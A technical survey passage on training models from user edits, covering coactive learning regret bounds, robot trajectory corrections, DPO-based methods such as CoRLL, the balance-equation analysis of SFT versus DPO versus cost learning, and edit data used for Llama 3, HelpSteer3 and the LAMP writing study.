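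Small improvements therefore increase the regret bound by a constant factor but don't change its 1/√T rate. Better feedback couldn't improve that rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a case in which every context involves a feature that no earlier context had, so past corrections don't help with new contexts. Even if the user always returns the best answer, the average regret can still be 2/√T, which equals the bound for α = 1.

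That case needs as many features as rounds. With a fixed number of features d, later methods do better. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) studies users who see a recommendation and then choose an option themselves. Its algorithm keeps the total regret, measured against what users chose, below a constant times (√d + d^(1/4)√D), where D is the total utility by which their choices fell short of the best. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For edits, the regret against the user's choices is the total improvement. If every edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the model's answer and the best one, D is at most (1 − α)/α times the total improvement. The total improvement is then at most a constant plus a multiple of its own square root, so it stays below a fixed ceiling however long the exchange lasts.

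In simulations on a Yahoo web search dataset, the perceptron had higher regret with α = 0.1 than with α = 1, but the difference was far smaller than the tenfold increase that the factor 1/α suggests. α is the minimum share of the gap that an edit must close, and many edits at α = 0.1 closed much more than a tenth. When the simulated users followed human relevance labels, which no linear formula fits exactly, regret levelled off above zero.

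*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), a longer treatment of the theory, shows that edits need to be improvements only on average. It lets slack be negative, so an unusually good edit can offset a bad one. If the system updates its weights once every k rounds, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √k.

### Correcting a robot's path

Plans suit this kind of feedback because people can often see that a plan is wrong without being able to produce the ideal one. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught Baxter, a two-armed robot, to move groceries at a checkout. The context x was the objects and their surroundings, and the draft y was a trajectory, the arm's path through a series of waypoints. A perfect trajectory is hard to demonstrate because a person would have to set every joint of the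 arm at every moment.

Users could improve a trajectory in two ways. In re-ranking, the robot's software showed its candidate trajectories in order, and the user clicked the first one that was better than the top one. Users could also take hold of the arm, while its motors compensated for gravity, and move one bad waypoint, for example away from a flower that the robot was about to pass with a knife. The perceptron then updated its weights on features such as the object's tilt, the elbow's position and the distance between a sharp item and a person.

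To test the method, an expert rated 1,300 trajectories for 16 tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The learner never saw these ratings. The table shows how well each method ranked the trajectories, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. A score of 1 means that the best-rated trajectories came first. Depending on the task, what mattered most was the moved object, the things around it or a person nearby.

| Method | Object | Surroundings | Person | Mean |
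|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest-path style planner, no preferences | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| hand-written rules | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| corrections treated as the best trajectory | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| corrections treated as improvements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The methods in the last two rows both learn from user corrections. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference between them to contradictions. If a user improves the same path twice, a method that treats each correction as optimal must try to fit two different "best" trajectories. The two corrections are consistent if each is treated only as an improvement.

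Five people from outside the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks each. On average, a task took about three re-rankings, two moved waypoints and five and a half minutes. Within five corrections, the users' robots did better than a ranking model trained beforehand on the expert's labels. The users stopped when they were satisfied, though their average ratings of their own results ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5. They relied more on moving the arm for harder tasks.

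Moving the arm mattered for a reason that also applies to text. If every trajectory on the list is bad and the list is in the right order, re-ranking gives the learner no correction, so it is stuck. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) proves a severe version of this for users who pick the better of two options that the system offers. When the number of possible answers is exponential in the number of features, there are cases in which any learner's total regret keeps growing with the number of rounds until it is exponentially large. An editor can add an option that the system didn't offer. But an editor who considers only small changes to the draft is closer to the user with a short list, and anchoring pushes editors toward small changes.

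Jain, Sharma and colleagues later used the method on a second robot and gave users three ways to make corrections (*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, 2016).

### Training a language model

A language model has no short list of features with a weight for each, so the perceptron's bound doesn't apply to it. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, replace the perceptron with any method that learns to rank pairs of texts, and prove

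$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{\bar\Delta(T)}{\alpha T}.$$

Here Δ̄(T) is the sum of the utility differences in the pairs that the model ranked wrongly when they arrived. The model shows the text it ranks highest, so every edit that improves the text reveals a ranking error and adds the size of the improvement to Δ̄(T). For the perceptron, Δ̄(T) is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the earlier bound.

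The proof mostly rearranges the definition of α-informative feedback, and the hard question is whether Δ̄(T) grows more slowly than T. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula for deep networks. The same problem arises in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), which treats robot correction as a form of online imitation. Its general bound for coactive learning lets total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't guarantee learning. The bound falls to √T only when the utility is linear.

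Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO as the ranking method. The current model writes one or more candidate texts, and the algorithm shows the user the one with the highest DPO-implied reward, meaning the one whose probability has risen most relative to the frozen starting model. The user returns an improved version. After a batch of typically 64 of these pairs, the algorithm updates the model with one DPO step, and the updated model writes the next drafts. The corrections are therefore on-policy data, or nearly so, unlike a translation company's archive of corrections to an older system.

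Language models took the place of human editors in the experiments. For each task, Tucker and colleagues trained an "expert" language model and treated the reward it had learned as the true utility. In one condition, the expert wrote several answers, and the simulated user returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In another, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and one with 13 billion to act as a helpful assistant. For comparison, they also trained models on dueling feedback, in which the user chooses between two of the model's outputs. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

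| Task | Slightly better texts | The same, with wrong-way pairs | Choice between two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

Rewriting the last five tokens was enough for the summariser to learn something. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the model learned faster from better feedback, but it improved at every level of α tested, down to 0.1.

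The comparison with dueling feedback somewhat favors the edits, because each simulated improvement contained text from a stronger model, while a choice between two outputs only ranked texts the model had written itself. Tucker and colleagues say the two kinds of feedback aren't directly comparable, because edits arise as a by-product of use and choices between outputs require a labeller.

Evidence from real users is less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) took feedback from users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, in two large collections of chat logs. Using the content of those messages improved a model on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. A follow-up message is a vaguer signal than an edit, so this result doesn't apply directly to edits.

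Misra and colleagues also derive an online algorithm for language models, and its average regret goes to zero. They measure regret by edit cost instead of utility. They also replace α with a "balance equation", which relates the odds of an edit versus the reverse edit to the quality of the two texts.

### Inconsistent users and harmful edits

All these guarantees compare the system with one fixed utility function. That function can describe a person whose wishes vary with the situation if the context x shows which case applies, but it can't describe two people with opposite tastes if nothing in x tells them apart. Suppose Ana wants requests as questions, Ben wants them as commands, and they take turns with one shared perceptron that shows a command whenever the scores tie. Ana turns the first command into a question, which raises the weight for questions to 1. Ben gets a question and changes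 it back, which returns the weight to 0, so Ana gets a command again. Each of them corrects every draft they get, and the system never learns either preference. Separate weights for each user would fix this after one edit from Ana, since Ben's weights would stay at 0 and the tie would already give him a command.

More data shrinks every part of the bound except the slack term. With α = 0.1, an average slack of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the limit on regret, whether after ten rounds or ten million. A lower α needs less slack but means dividing by a smaller number. The bound holds for every α at once, so the tightest limit comes from the α that gives the lowest total.

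Slack depends on how bad the harmful edits are as well as how many there are, so a count alone can mislead. In Tucker and colleagues' noisy runs, the share of pairs in which the "improved" text was worse than the draft passed 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant, and the models still learned. These errors arose when the expert failed to beat the draft and the simulated user returned the expert's best attempt anyway. Even when the researchers added errors on purpose, in the film review task, they chose the best of the texts that were worse than the draft. The harmful edits therefore tended to make the text only slightly worse. The experiments don't show what happens when fewer edits are harmful but those edits make the text much worse.

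*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of systems in which people correct the outlines of objects in images, also points out that a correction isn't informative just because a person made it. Even a sensible edit can count as slack if the reason for it isn't in x. For example, someone might correctly change a date to "Thursday" when "Friday" would be right for the same x on another day. A utility that depends only on x and the text can't rank each date above the other, so one of the two edits must go against it.

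## Should an edited text be used as a target, as a preference or as a cost?

Coactive learning describes how quickly drafts can improve if users keep improving them, but a developer with a log of past edits still has to choose a training method. Misra and colleagues use one theory to compare treating an edit as a target, a preference or a cost, and they test two of these methods on simulated users. In their analysis, the best choice depends largely on how thoroughly users correct a draft.

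### Training on a log, then serving the user

The setting has two phases. In the offline phase, the developer has n records (x, y, y′). A reference model π_ref wrote the drafts and is also the starting point for fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues model the user as a probability distribution q(y′ | x, y), the chance that a person who sees draft y in context x turns it into y′, including the chance that they leave it unchanged. The distribution q is unknown, and the records contain only samples from it.

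In the online phase, the model answers T further requests, and the goal is to minimize the total edit cost of its drafts. The model may keep adapting, but T is usually too small for more fine-tuning.

Let c(x, y) be the average edit cost of draft y in context x. The ideal model π* minimises the average edit cost plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. The solution is

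$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text starts from its probability under the reference model and loses more of it the more correction it attracts.

Using edits as targets or as preferences means minimising the SFT or DPO loss, respectively, averaged over the log. To use them as costs, regression first fits a cost model f by minimising the average of (f(x, y) − c)² over the log, where c is the recorded edit cost. Reinforcement learning then minimises the predicted cost plus the β penalty.

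The cost model is trained only on the reference model's drafts, so its predictions for other texts can be far off, and reinforcement learning would steer the model toward texts whose predicted cost is too low. To prevent this, the theoretical method considers every cost model that fits the log about as well as the best one and assigns each text the highest cost that any of them predicts. Computing this pessimistic cost is impractical in general, and Misra and colleagues use it only in their proofs.

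### The balance equation

To connect edits with the ideal model, Misra and colleagues assume that users obey a *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the ideal model gives text A a probability of 0.8 and text B a probability of 0.2. The equation then requires users to turn a B draft into A four times as often as they turn an A draft into B. For example, they might change 40% of B drafts into A and 10% of A drafts into B, and leave the rest alone. The equation fixes only the ratio, so users can make mistakes and contradict each other as long as their edits favor better texts in the right proportion.

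The Bradley–Terry model follows from this. A and B can enter the log as a pair in two ways. Either the reference model writes B and the user changes it to A, or the reference model writes A and the user changes it to B. Leaving out x, the odds that A is the edited version are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)\, q(A \mid B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\, q(B \mid A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)\, \pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\, \pi^*(B)} = \frac{e^{-c(A)/\beta}}{e^{-c(B)/\beta}} = e^{(c(B)-c(A))/\beta}.$$

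The first step uses the balance equation. The second inserts the formula for π*, and the reference probabilities and Z cancel. Odds of e^z correspond to a probability of σ(z), so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(B) - c(A)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is Bradley–Terry with −c/β as the score. The formula in the paper's main text omits the division by β, but the appendix includes it, and the example shows that the appendix is right. If every change has a cost of 1, then c(B) = 0.4 and c(A) = 0.1. If the reference model also writes each text half the time, 20% of all drafts change from B to A and 5% from A to B, so A wins 80% of the pairs. Ideal odds of 4 to 1 require e^(0.3/β) = 4, which gives β = 0.216. The formula then gives σ(0.3/0.216) = 0.80 with the division and σ(0.3) = 0.57 without it.

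The missing factor matters for training because the standard DPO loss multiplies its logarithms by β. Misra and colleagues omit β from the loss in their proof but include it in their experiments. On the example's data, the loss without β is lowest at the ideal ratio, where A is four times as likely as B. The standard loss with β = 0.216 is lowest when A is about 600 times as likely. The resulting model still favors A, the lower-cost text, but is much further from the reference model than the ideal model is.

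β can't be chosen freely here either. With β = 0.1, the ideal model in the example would favour A by 20 to 1, and the balance equation would not hold for a user who makes the two edits in a ratio of 4 to 1.

### What each method can guarantee

If the balance equation holds, editing moves the mix of drafts closer to the ideal mix. In the example, half of the drafts are A. Users leave 90% of the A drafts alone and turn 40% of the B drafts into A, so 65% of the edited texts are A. The distance from the ideal 80% falls from 30 points to 15.

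The general result is a *contraction lemma*. Let γ be the lowest probability, over all possible drafts, that the user turns a draft into the single best text, or leaves it alone if it is already that text. Write q∘π for the mix of texts after users have edited the drafts of model π. Then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert \le (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert,$$

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example γ is 0.4, so the lemma promises a distance of at most 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, and the actual distance is 0.15.

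Editing leaves the ideal mix unchanged. Of 100 drafts from the ideal model, 8 change from A to B and 8 from B to A. The proof therefore passes both mixes through the same user and compares the results. At least a share γ of each kind of draft ends up as the best text, which adds the same amount to both mixes. Only the remaining 1 − γ can carry over any of the original difference.

When edited texts are used as targets, SFT learns the mix of those texts, so with unlimited data it would write A 65% of the time in the example. Theorem 1 shows that, with enough records, the gap between SFT and the ideal is at most a chosen error ε plus a term that depends on 1 − γ and on how far the reference model is from the ideal. Halving ε takes four times as many records, but no number of records removes the second term, which is small if users usually make all the needed edits or if the reference model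 was already good.

Repeating the process does remove the leftover. If the developer deploys the fine-tuned model, collects new edits and fine-tunes again, the share of A rises from 65% to 72.5%, then to about 76%. Misra and colleagues prove that total regret under this loop grows roughly with √T when each round is longer than the last, but they did not test the loop.

When edits are used as preferences, the error bound in Theorem 2 has no term that remains as the data grows. DPO learns from how often one text is preferred to another, so an 80% preference rate is enough to recover the ideal ratio between their probabilities, even if users leave most drafts alone. The number of records needed grows with a coverage constant, which is small if the pairs in the log resemble the texts that candidate models would write. Misra and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust to users who edit only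 a little, because γ doesn't appear in the bound.

The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion. One step assumes that each edited version comes from the ideal model regardless of the draft, so that q(y′ | x, y) = π*(y′ | x). Under that assumption, the user in the example would turn B into A 80% of the time instead of 40%. The difference here is only a constant factor, but people who make only small changes never produce some pairs at all, so the log contains no direct comparison of those texts. The amount of data DPO needs therefore does depend on how people edit.

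**Costs.** Theorem 3 assumes that one of the candidate cost models is correct, instead of using the balance equation. The number of records needed then depends partly on how strongly the ideal model favours texts that the reference model rarely writes, measured by the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the reference model's drafts. If the ideal model almost always wrote a text that the reference model produces once in a thousand drafts, this average would be about 1,000. The number of records also depends on the complexity of the cost models, which is low for a linear formula with a few features and can be very high for a neural network.

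Misra and colleagues recommend SFT if the error it leaves is smaller than the error the developer can accept, and DPO if coverage is good. If neither condition holds, they recommend the cost method, provided that the ideal model stays close to the reference model and the cost follows a simple formula. All three theorems give upper bounds, so a method can do much better than its bound.

### Combining the methods

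Because a developer rarely knows which case applies, Misra and colleagues also try two combinations. *Early ensembling* trains one model on the DPO loss plus λ times the SFT loss. dCPO does much the same for translation, with a different preference loss. *Late ensembling* trains several models separately and chooses among them while serving the user.

The choice is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Misra and colleagues use the upper confidence bound algorithm. It tries each model once, and in every later round t it uses the model with the lowest value of

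$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where N is the number of times it has used the model and C is the total edit cost of those drafts. The second term is a discount for models with a short record. Suppose that after 60 rounds three models have average costs of 60, 100 and 120 tokens, and the algorithm has used them 40, 10 and 10 times. With α = 150 the values are 12, 4 and 24, so the algorithm gives the second model another chance even though the first has the better average.

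Misra and colleagues set α to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, and did not tune it. Their method uses the edit cost only to choose between models, and the models' parameters do not change during the online phase.

### The test with simulated users

The experiments reuse two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, that Gao and colleagues built for CIPHER, their method for inferring what a writer wants. The articles come from four sources, and each source has a hidden list of preferences, such as a respectful tone or a professional greeting. The model is given neither the list nor the name of the source, so it has to recognise the kind of article and learn which style goes with it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts. A second model, Qwen3 32B, played the user and edited the drafts to fit the list.

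A *strong user* edits for every preference on the list, while a *weak user* edits for only some of them each time. The same text would satisfy both, but a weak user's edits move towards it more slowly, so γ is smaller. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each kind of user, then tested each method on 200 new rounds, always with a strong user. The weak-user columns below therefore show how models trained on partial corrections perform with a user who corrects everything.

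The table gives the average edit distance per draft, divided by the length of the draft, over three runs. Lower is better. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 |
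| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 |
| early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 |

SFT on strong users' summaries removed over 40% of the edit cost, while SFT on weak users' summaries removed almost none. If the list specifies a brief summary in the second person with bullet points, a weak user might only shorten the draft. A model that imitates thousands of these summaries learns to write half-corrected ones, and the strong user in the test then has to make the remaining corrections, which are the leftover in Theorem 1.

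The evidence that DPO handles weak users better is mixed. For emails, DPO beat SFT with both kinds of user data and had the same cost with each. For summaries with data from weak users, DPO's lead over SFT (a cost of 0.827 against 0.930) is smaller than the spread of 0.19 between SFT's runs. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, SFT was slightly ahead, at 0.770 against 0.780.

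With strong users' summaries, DPO did worse than no training. DPO and early ensembling both produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit, and the user would have had to delete the repetition. Misra and colleagues therefore cut off every method's outputs at the point where they began to repeat 200 consecutive characters. The DPO figures include this truncation, which a deployed system would also need. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the repetition, but the DPO loss may have fallen while y and y′ both became less likely and texts outside the log, such as loops, became more likely.

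Early ensembling was clearly best for summaries, but on emails with weak users it was barely better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect a poor choice of λ. They tuned every method by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edited versions. This is the SFT objective, and it may be a poor guide to how much correction the model's own drafts will need. Even where early ensembling worked well, the model sometimes mixed up the styles. It wrote plain prose when the hidden list called for a question-and-answer format, and questions and answers when another list called for foreshadowing and emojis.

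Late ensembling had the smallest worst gap, though it was not the best method in any single setting. Its lead over early ensembling was 0.002, and its results varied by 0.04 between runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the user, the two methods' worst gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, again too close to separate. The bandit uses inferior models in some rounds, so it will usually do worse than the best one. But the developer doesn't have to know in advance which model is best.

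Misra and colleagues did not run the cost method because they found it hard to implement. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with an edit-distance reward, but on code repair, without users. Its reward combines a term for whether the repaired code works with an edit-distance term that has ten times the weight, and a failed repair scores −0.2. A program can calculate this reward for any repair the model tries, but a user's edit cost exists only for drafts that a person has seen, so the cost method needs a cost model.

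Edit distance is also a rough measure of editing effort. *MindCopilot* (2026) reports that a measure giving more weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning tracks people's effort more closely than ordinary edit distance does. Direct comparisons of edits as targets, preferences and costs are still rare. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a DPO loss for edits to a model's reasoning, but trains on the edits as targets and leaves the comparison for future work.

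### Users who don't fit the equation

The experiments measured edit costs but not q, so they don't test the balance equation. Misra and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

If a user never edits, the probability of an edit in either direction between two different drafts is 0, so the ratio is undefined. Multiplying out the fractions gives 0 = 0, which any ideal model satisfies. The second half of the assumption, that γ is above 0, fails because this user never turns a poor draft into the best one. Every draft also has an edit cost of 0, which makes the ideal model identical to the reference model. The theory therefore treats the user as perfectly satisfied, but the log would look the same if the user sent every draft unread, or gave up and wrote the email elsewhere.

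Users who edit inconsistently can satisfy the equation if their inconsistency is random, like the user who sometimes turns A into B, but not if their edits tend to go in a cycle. Suppose someone makes casual drafts formal, formal drafts short and short drafts casual, each four times as often as the reverse. The ideal model would have to make formal drafts four times as likely as casual ones, short drafts four times as likely as formal ones and casual drafts four times as likely as short ones. This is impossible because casual drafts would have to be 64 times as likely as themselves, so the guarantees for SFT and DPO don't apply to this user.

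For a given user, the equation can also hold for only one reference model, because π* is built from π_ref. If the developer in the A and B example switches to a model that writes A 75% of the time, the ideal odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. The user is still four times as likely to change a B draft to A as to change an A draft to B, so the equation no longer holds. Only a quarter of the drafts are now B, so 10% of all drafts change from B to A and 7.5% from A to B. The win rate of A in the log falls from 80% to 57%, although the user's taste is the same. A similar problem arises with archives of corrections to an older system, like those that Dhaipule and colleagues describe, because the model in training did not write the drafts.

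Finally, q depends only on the context and the draft, but people also use outside knowledge when they edit. If clinicians often add a test result that isn't in x, the ideal model under the equation gives notes with such results a high probability, and a model that matched it would invent test results. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on their unfiltered simulated edits, its factual accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

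## How are edited answers used to train general language models?

Misra and colleagues worked with simulated users, but companies that build general chat models can pay people to improve the models' answers. These companies have to define what counts as an improvement, and editing a long answer is slow. Some projects therefore ask people only for comments and have a model rewrite the answers.

### The edited answer as a third rank

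Meta added an editing step when it collected preference data for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators talked with the models and compared answers from two different models at each turn. They chose the better answer and rated it as significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own text. This produced three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

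Meta reports that "a portion" of its preference data had three ranks, but it gives no percentage and doesn't separate the answers that people rewrote from those that the model revised.

Adding the edited answer as a third rank changes what the reward model learns about the chosen answer. Suppose the rejected email is "Send the report Friday", the chosen one is "Please send the report by Friday" and the annotator edits it to "Could you send the report by Friday?" A partly trained reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1. With only the first two emails, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen email's score up with a gradient of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If training compares all three emails pair by pair, the loss pushes the edited email's score up with a gradient of 0.77, the chosen one's down with 0.23 and the rejected one's down with 0.54. The chosen email still beats the rejected one, but the reward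 model no longer learns to score it as the best answer.

Meta trained the reward model on all preference data from every round, except pairs where the annotator saw little difference between the two models' answers. The annotator's rating of that difference compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so it doesn't measure how much the edit helped.

The edited answers probably influenced Llama 3 mostly through this reward model. Models wrote many of the targets for supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt from the annotators, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. So an edited answer could affect which machine-written answer became a target without becoming one itself.

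After fine-tuning, Meta trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest preference data, which came from models close to the one in training. Three ranked answers can supply three DPO pairs, but Meta mentions only chosen and rejected answers in its account of this stage, so it's unclear which pairs it used. Meta also added the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. The combined loss has the same form as the early ensemble that Misra and colleagues tested. Meta repeated the whole process six times. It doesn't compare results with and without the edited answers in its accounts of the reward model and DPO, so outsiders can't tell how much those answers helped.

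When Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, annotators also edited its messages to keep an early mistake, like a bad search, from spoiling the rest of the answer. Answering one question could take several messages, so annotators compared two candidates for each message in turn. If both had major problems, they edited one, and the conversation continued from the corrected message. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to fix.

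### Training a separate editor

NVIDIA published a much more detailed account of its edit data a year later. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had different people find the faults and fix them. The questions came mostly from public logs of real chats and covered general topics, science, programming and 13 natural languages. The work had three steps:

1. Three to five annotators read each answer and wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback, starting with a verdict that ranged from "not" to "perfectly" helpful.
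2. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most. They dropped answers that most annotators had called perfect, which left nothing to fix, or not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite.
3. Other annotators edited the remaining answers to follow the comments, and wrote a summary of what they had changed.

More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part, and the rules barred them from using language models. The data contains feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. Editors sometimes ignored a comment, so Wang and colleagues had a language model check each summary of changes and removed the comments the edit hadn't addressed.

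Early in the project, many editors changed what they personally thought was wrong instead of what the comments asked for. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. When the researchers had the tasks redone, the new edits lengthened the same answers by 33 characters on average. They kept both versions as preference pairs, with the edit that followed the comments marked as better.

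The researchers then trained two models from Llama 3.3 70B. The feedback model learned to write comments like the annotators', and the edit model learned to produce the edited answer from the question, the original answer and the comments. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token loss encouraged this copying. If an edit keeps 95% of an answer, a model that copies the answer gets 95% of the target tokens right.

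To stop the copying, they trained a reward model on 3,274 answers, each with a good edit. The good edit beat an edit that ignored the comments in half of the pairs and an unchanged copy in the other half. Reinforcement learning with this reward model ended the plain copying.

When the system is in use, one model writes an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chat model that NVIDIA had already trained. Arena Hard contains difficult questions and AlpacaEval easy ones. Higher scores are better, and the 95% margin of error on Arena Hard is about 1.5 points either way.

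| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chat model alone | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| it comments on and edits its own answers | 84.6 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| trained comments, the chat model edits | 85.4 | 66.2 | 2,321 |
| trained edits without comments | 84.5 | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| trained comments and edits, SFT only | 86.4 | 64.4 | 2,284 |
| trained comments and edits, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 | 2,614 |

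On difficult questions, using both trained models gave the best result, and an edit model that saw no comments did no better than leaving the answer unedited. On easy questions, the edit model did better without comments. Most of the differences on Arena Hard are about as large as the margin of error, so the ranking is only suggestive. The gain is clearer for a weaker starting model, Llama 3.3, which rose from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard.

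The largest gains came from repetition. The score reached 92.7 with 8 answers for each question, about 16 useful comments on each answer and a separate model to choose the best result. Picking the best of 16 plain answers, which takes a similar amount of computation, gave 88.5, but part of the difference comes from a newer selection model. With the same selection model, the figure was 91.0. In a small test, human annotators compared the full system with the chat model on 50 questions. Of the 44 usable comparisons, they preferred the edited answer in 16 and the plain one in 7, and 21 were ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

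Until then, the edits had improved a separate editor and left the chat model unchanged. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned chat models on the full system's answers to about 22,000 questions. Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but it also learned from a stronger model, because the Nemotron model had written the first drafts. The Nemotron model, trained on improved versions of its own answers, rose from 85.0 to 88.4, which is a better estimate of how much the editing contributed.

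### Professional writers and the faults of machine prose

NVIDIA's annotators judged whether an answer was helpful, which is a poor measure of whether it was well written. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers used a language model to turn paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker* into the writing instructions for these models. The resulting collection, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), contains 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words and 8,035 edits.

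The researchers based their categories of fault on writers' descriptions. In a preliminary study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and labeled each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the roughly 50 labels into seven categories. In the main study, the writers selected a faulty passage, chose a category and typed a replacement. They picked "other" for only 10 of the 8,035 edits.

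| Fault | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "the sky seemed to hover" became "the sky hovered" |
| poor sentence structure | 20% | a long sentence about a drunk friend became several short ones |
| unnecessary exposition | 18% | an expressway that was "a concrete behemoth" now just "cast a long shadow" |
| cliché | 17% | loneliness no longer settled on a woman "like a heavy blanket" |
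| purple prose | 17% with the two below | sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" became "She cried." |
| lack of specific detail | | a doctor's reputation gained a list of the injuries he treated |
| inconsistent tense | | snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

The three models' paragraphs had much the same faults in similar proportions, and the writers, who didn't know which model had written each one, rated them about equally.

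Professional writers often disagreed about where the faults were. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they selected was 0.57 (1 is complete overlap), and 0.23 when the category of fault also had to match. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard some of this variety as useful, because different fixes to the same sentence keep the edited text from all sounding alike.

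The writers also rated each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used the edits and ratings to train a reward model for writing quality. They trained on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions collected by then. The model learned to choose the edited paragraph in each pair, shown in both orders, and to predict each paragraph's rating, adjusted for how strict or generous each rater was.

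They tested the model on 4,729 judgements from five datasets. For each one, it had to pick which of two texts people had judged better, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the test compares | Reward model trained on edits | AI-text detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| published human writing and AI imitations | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| longer stories by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
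| drafts and edits from LAMP | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| pairs of human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The average weights each dataset equally. If it weighted each judgement equally, the reward model would score about 70%, because it did no better than chance on the public judgements, which are the largest set. The near-perfect score in the first row shows only that the model can recognise machine-written prose, which the detector does just as well. The 67.3% on pairs of human texts is better evidence that the edits taught the model something about writing, although GPT-4o matched that score with five examples in its prompt.

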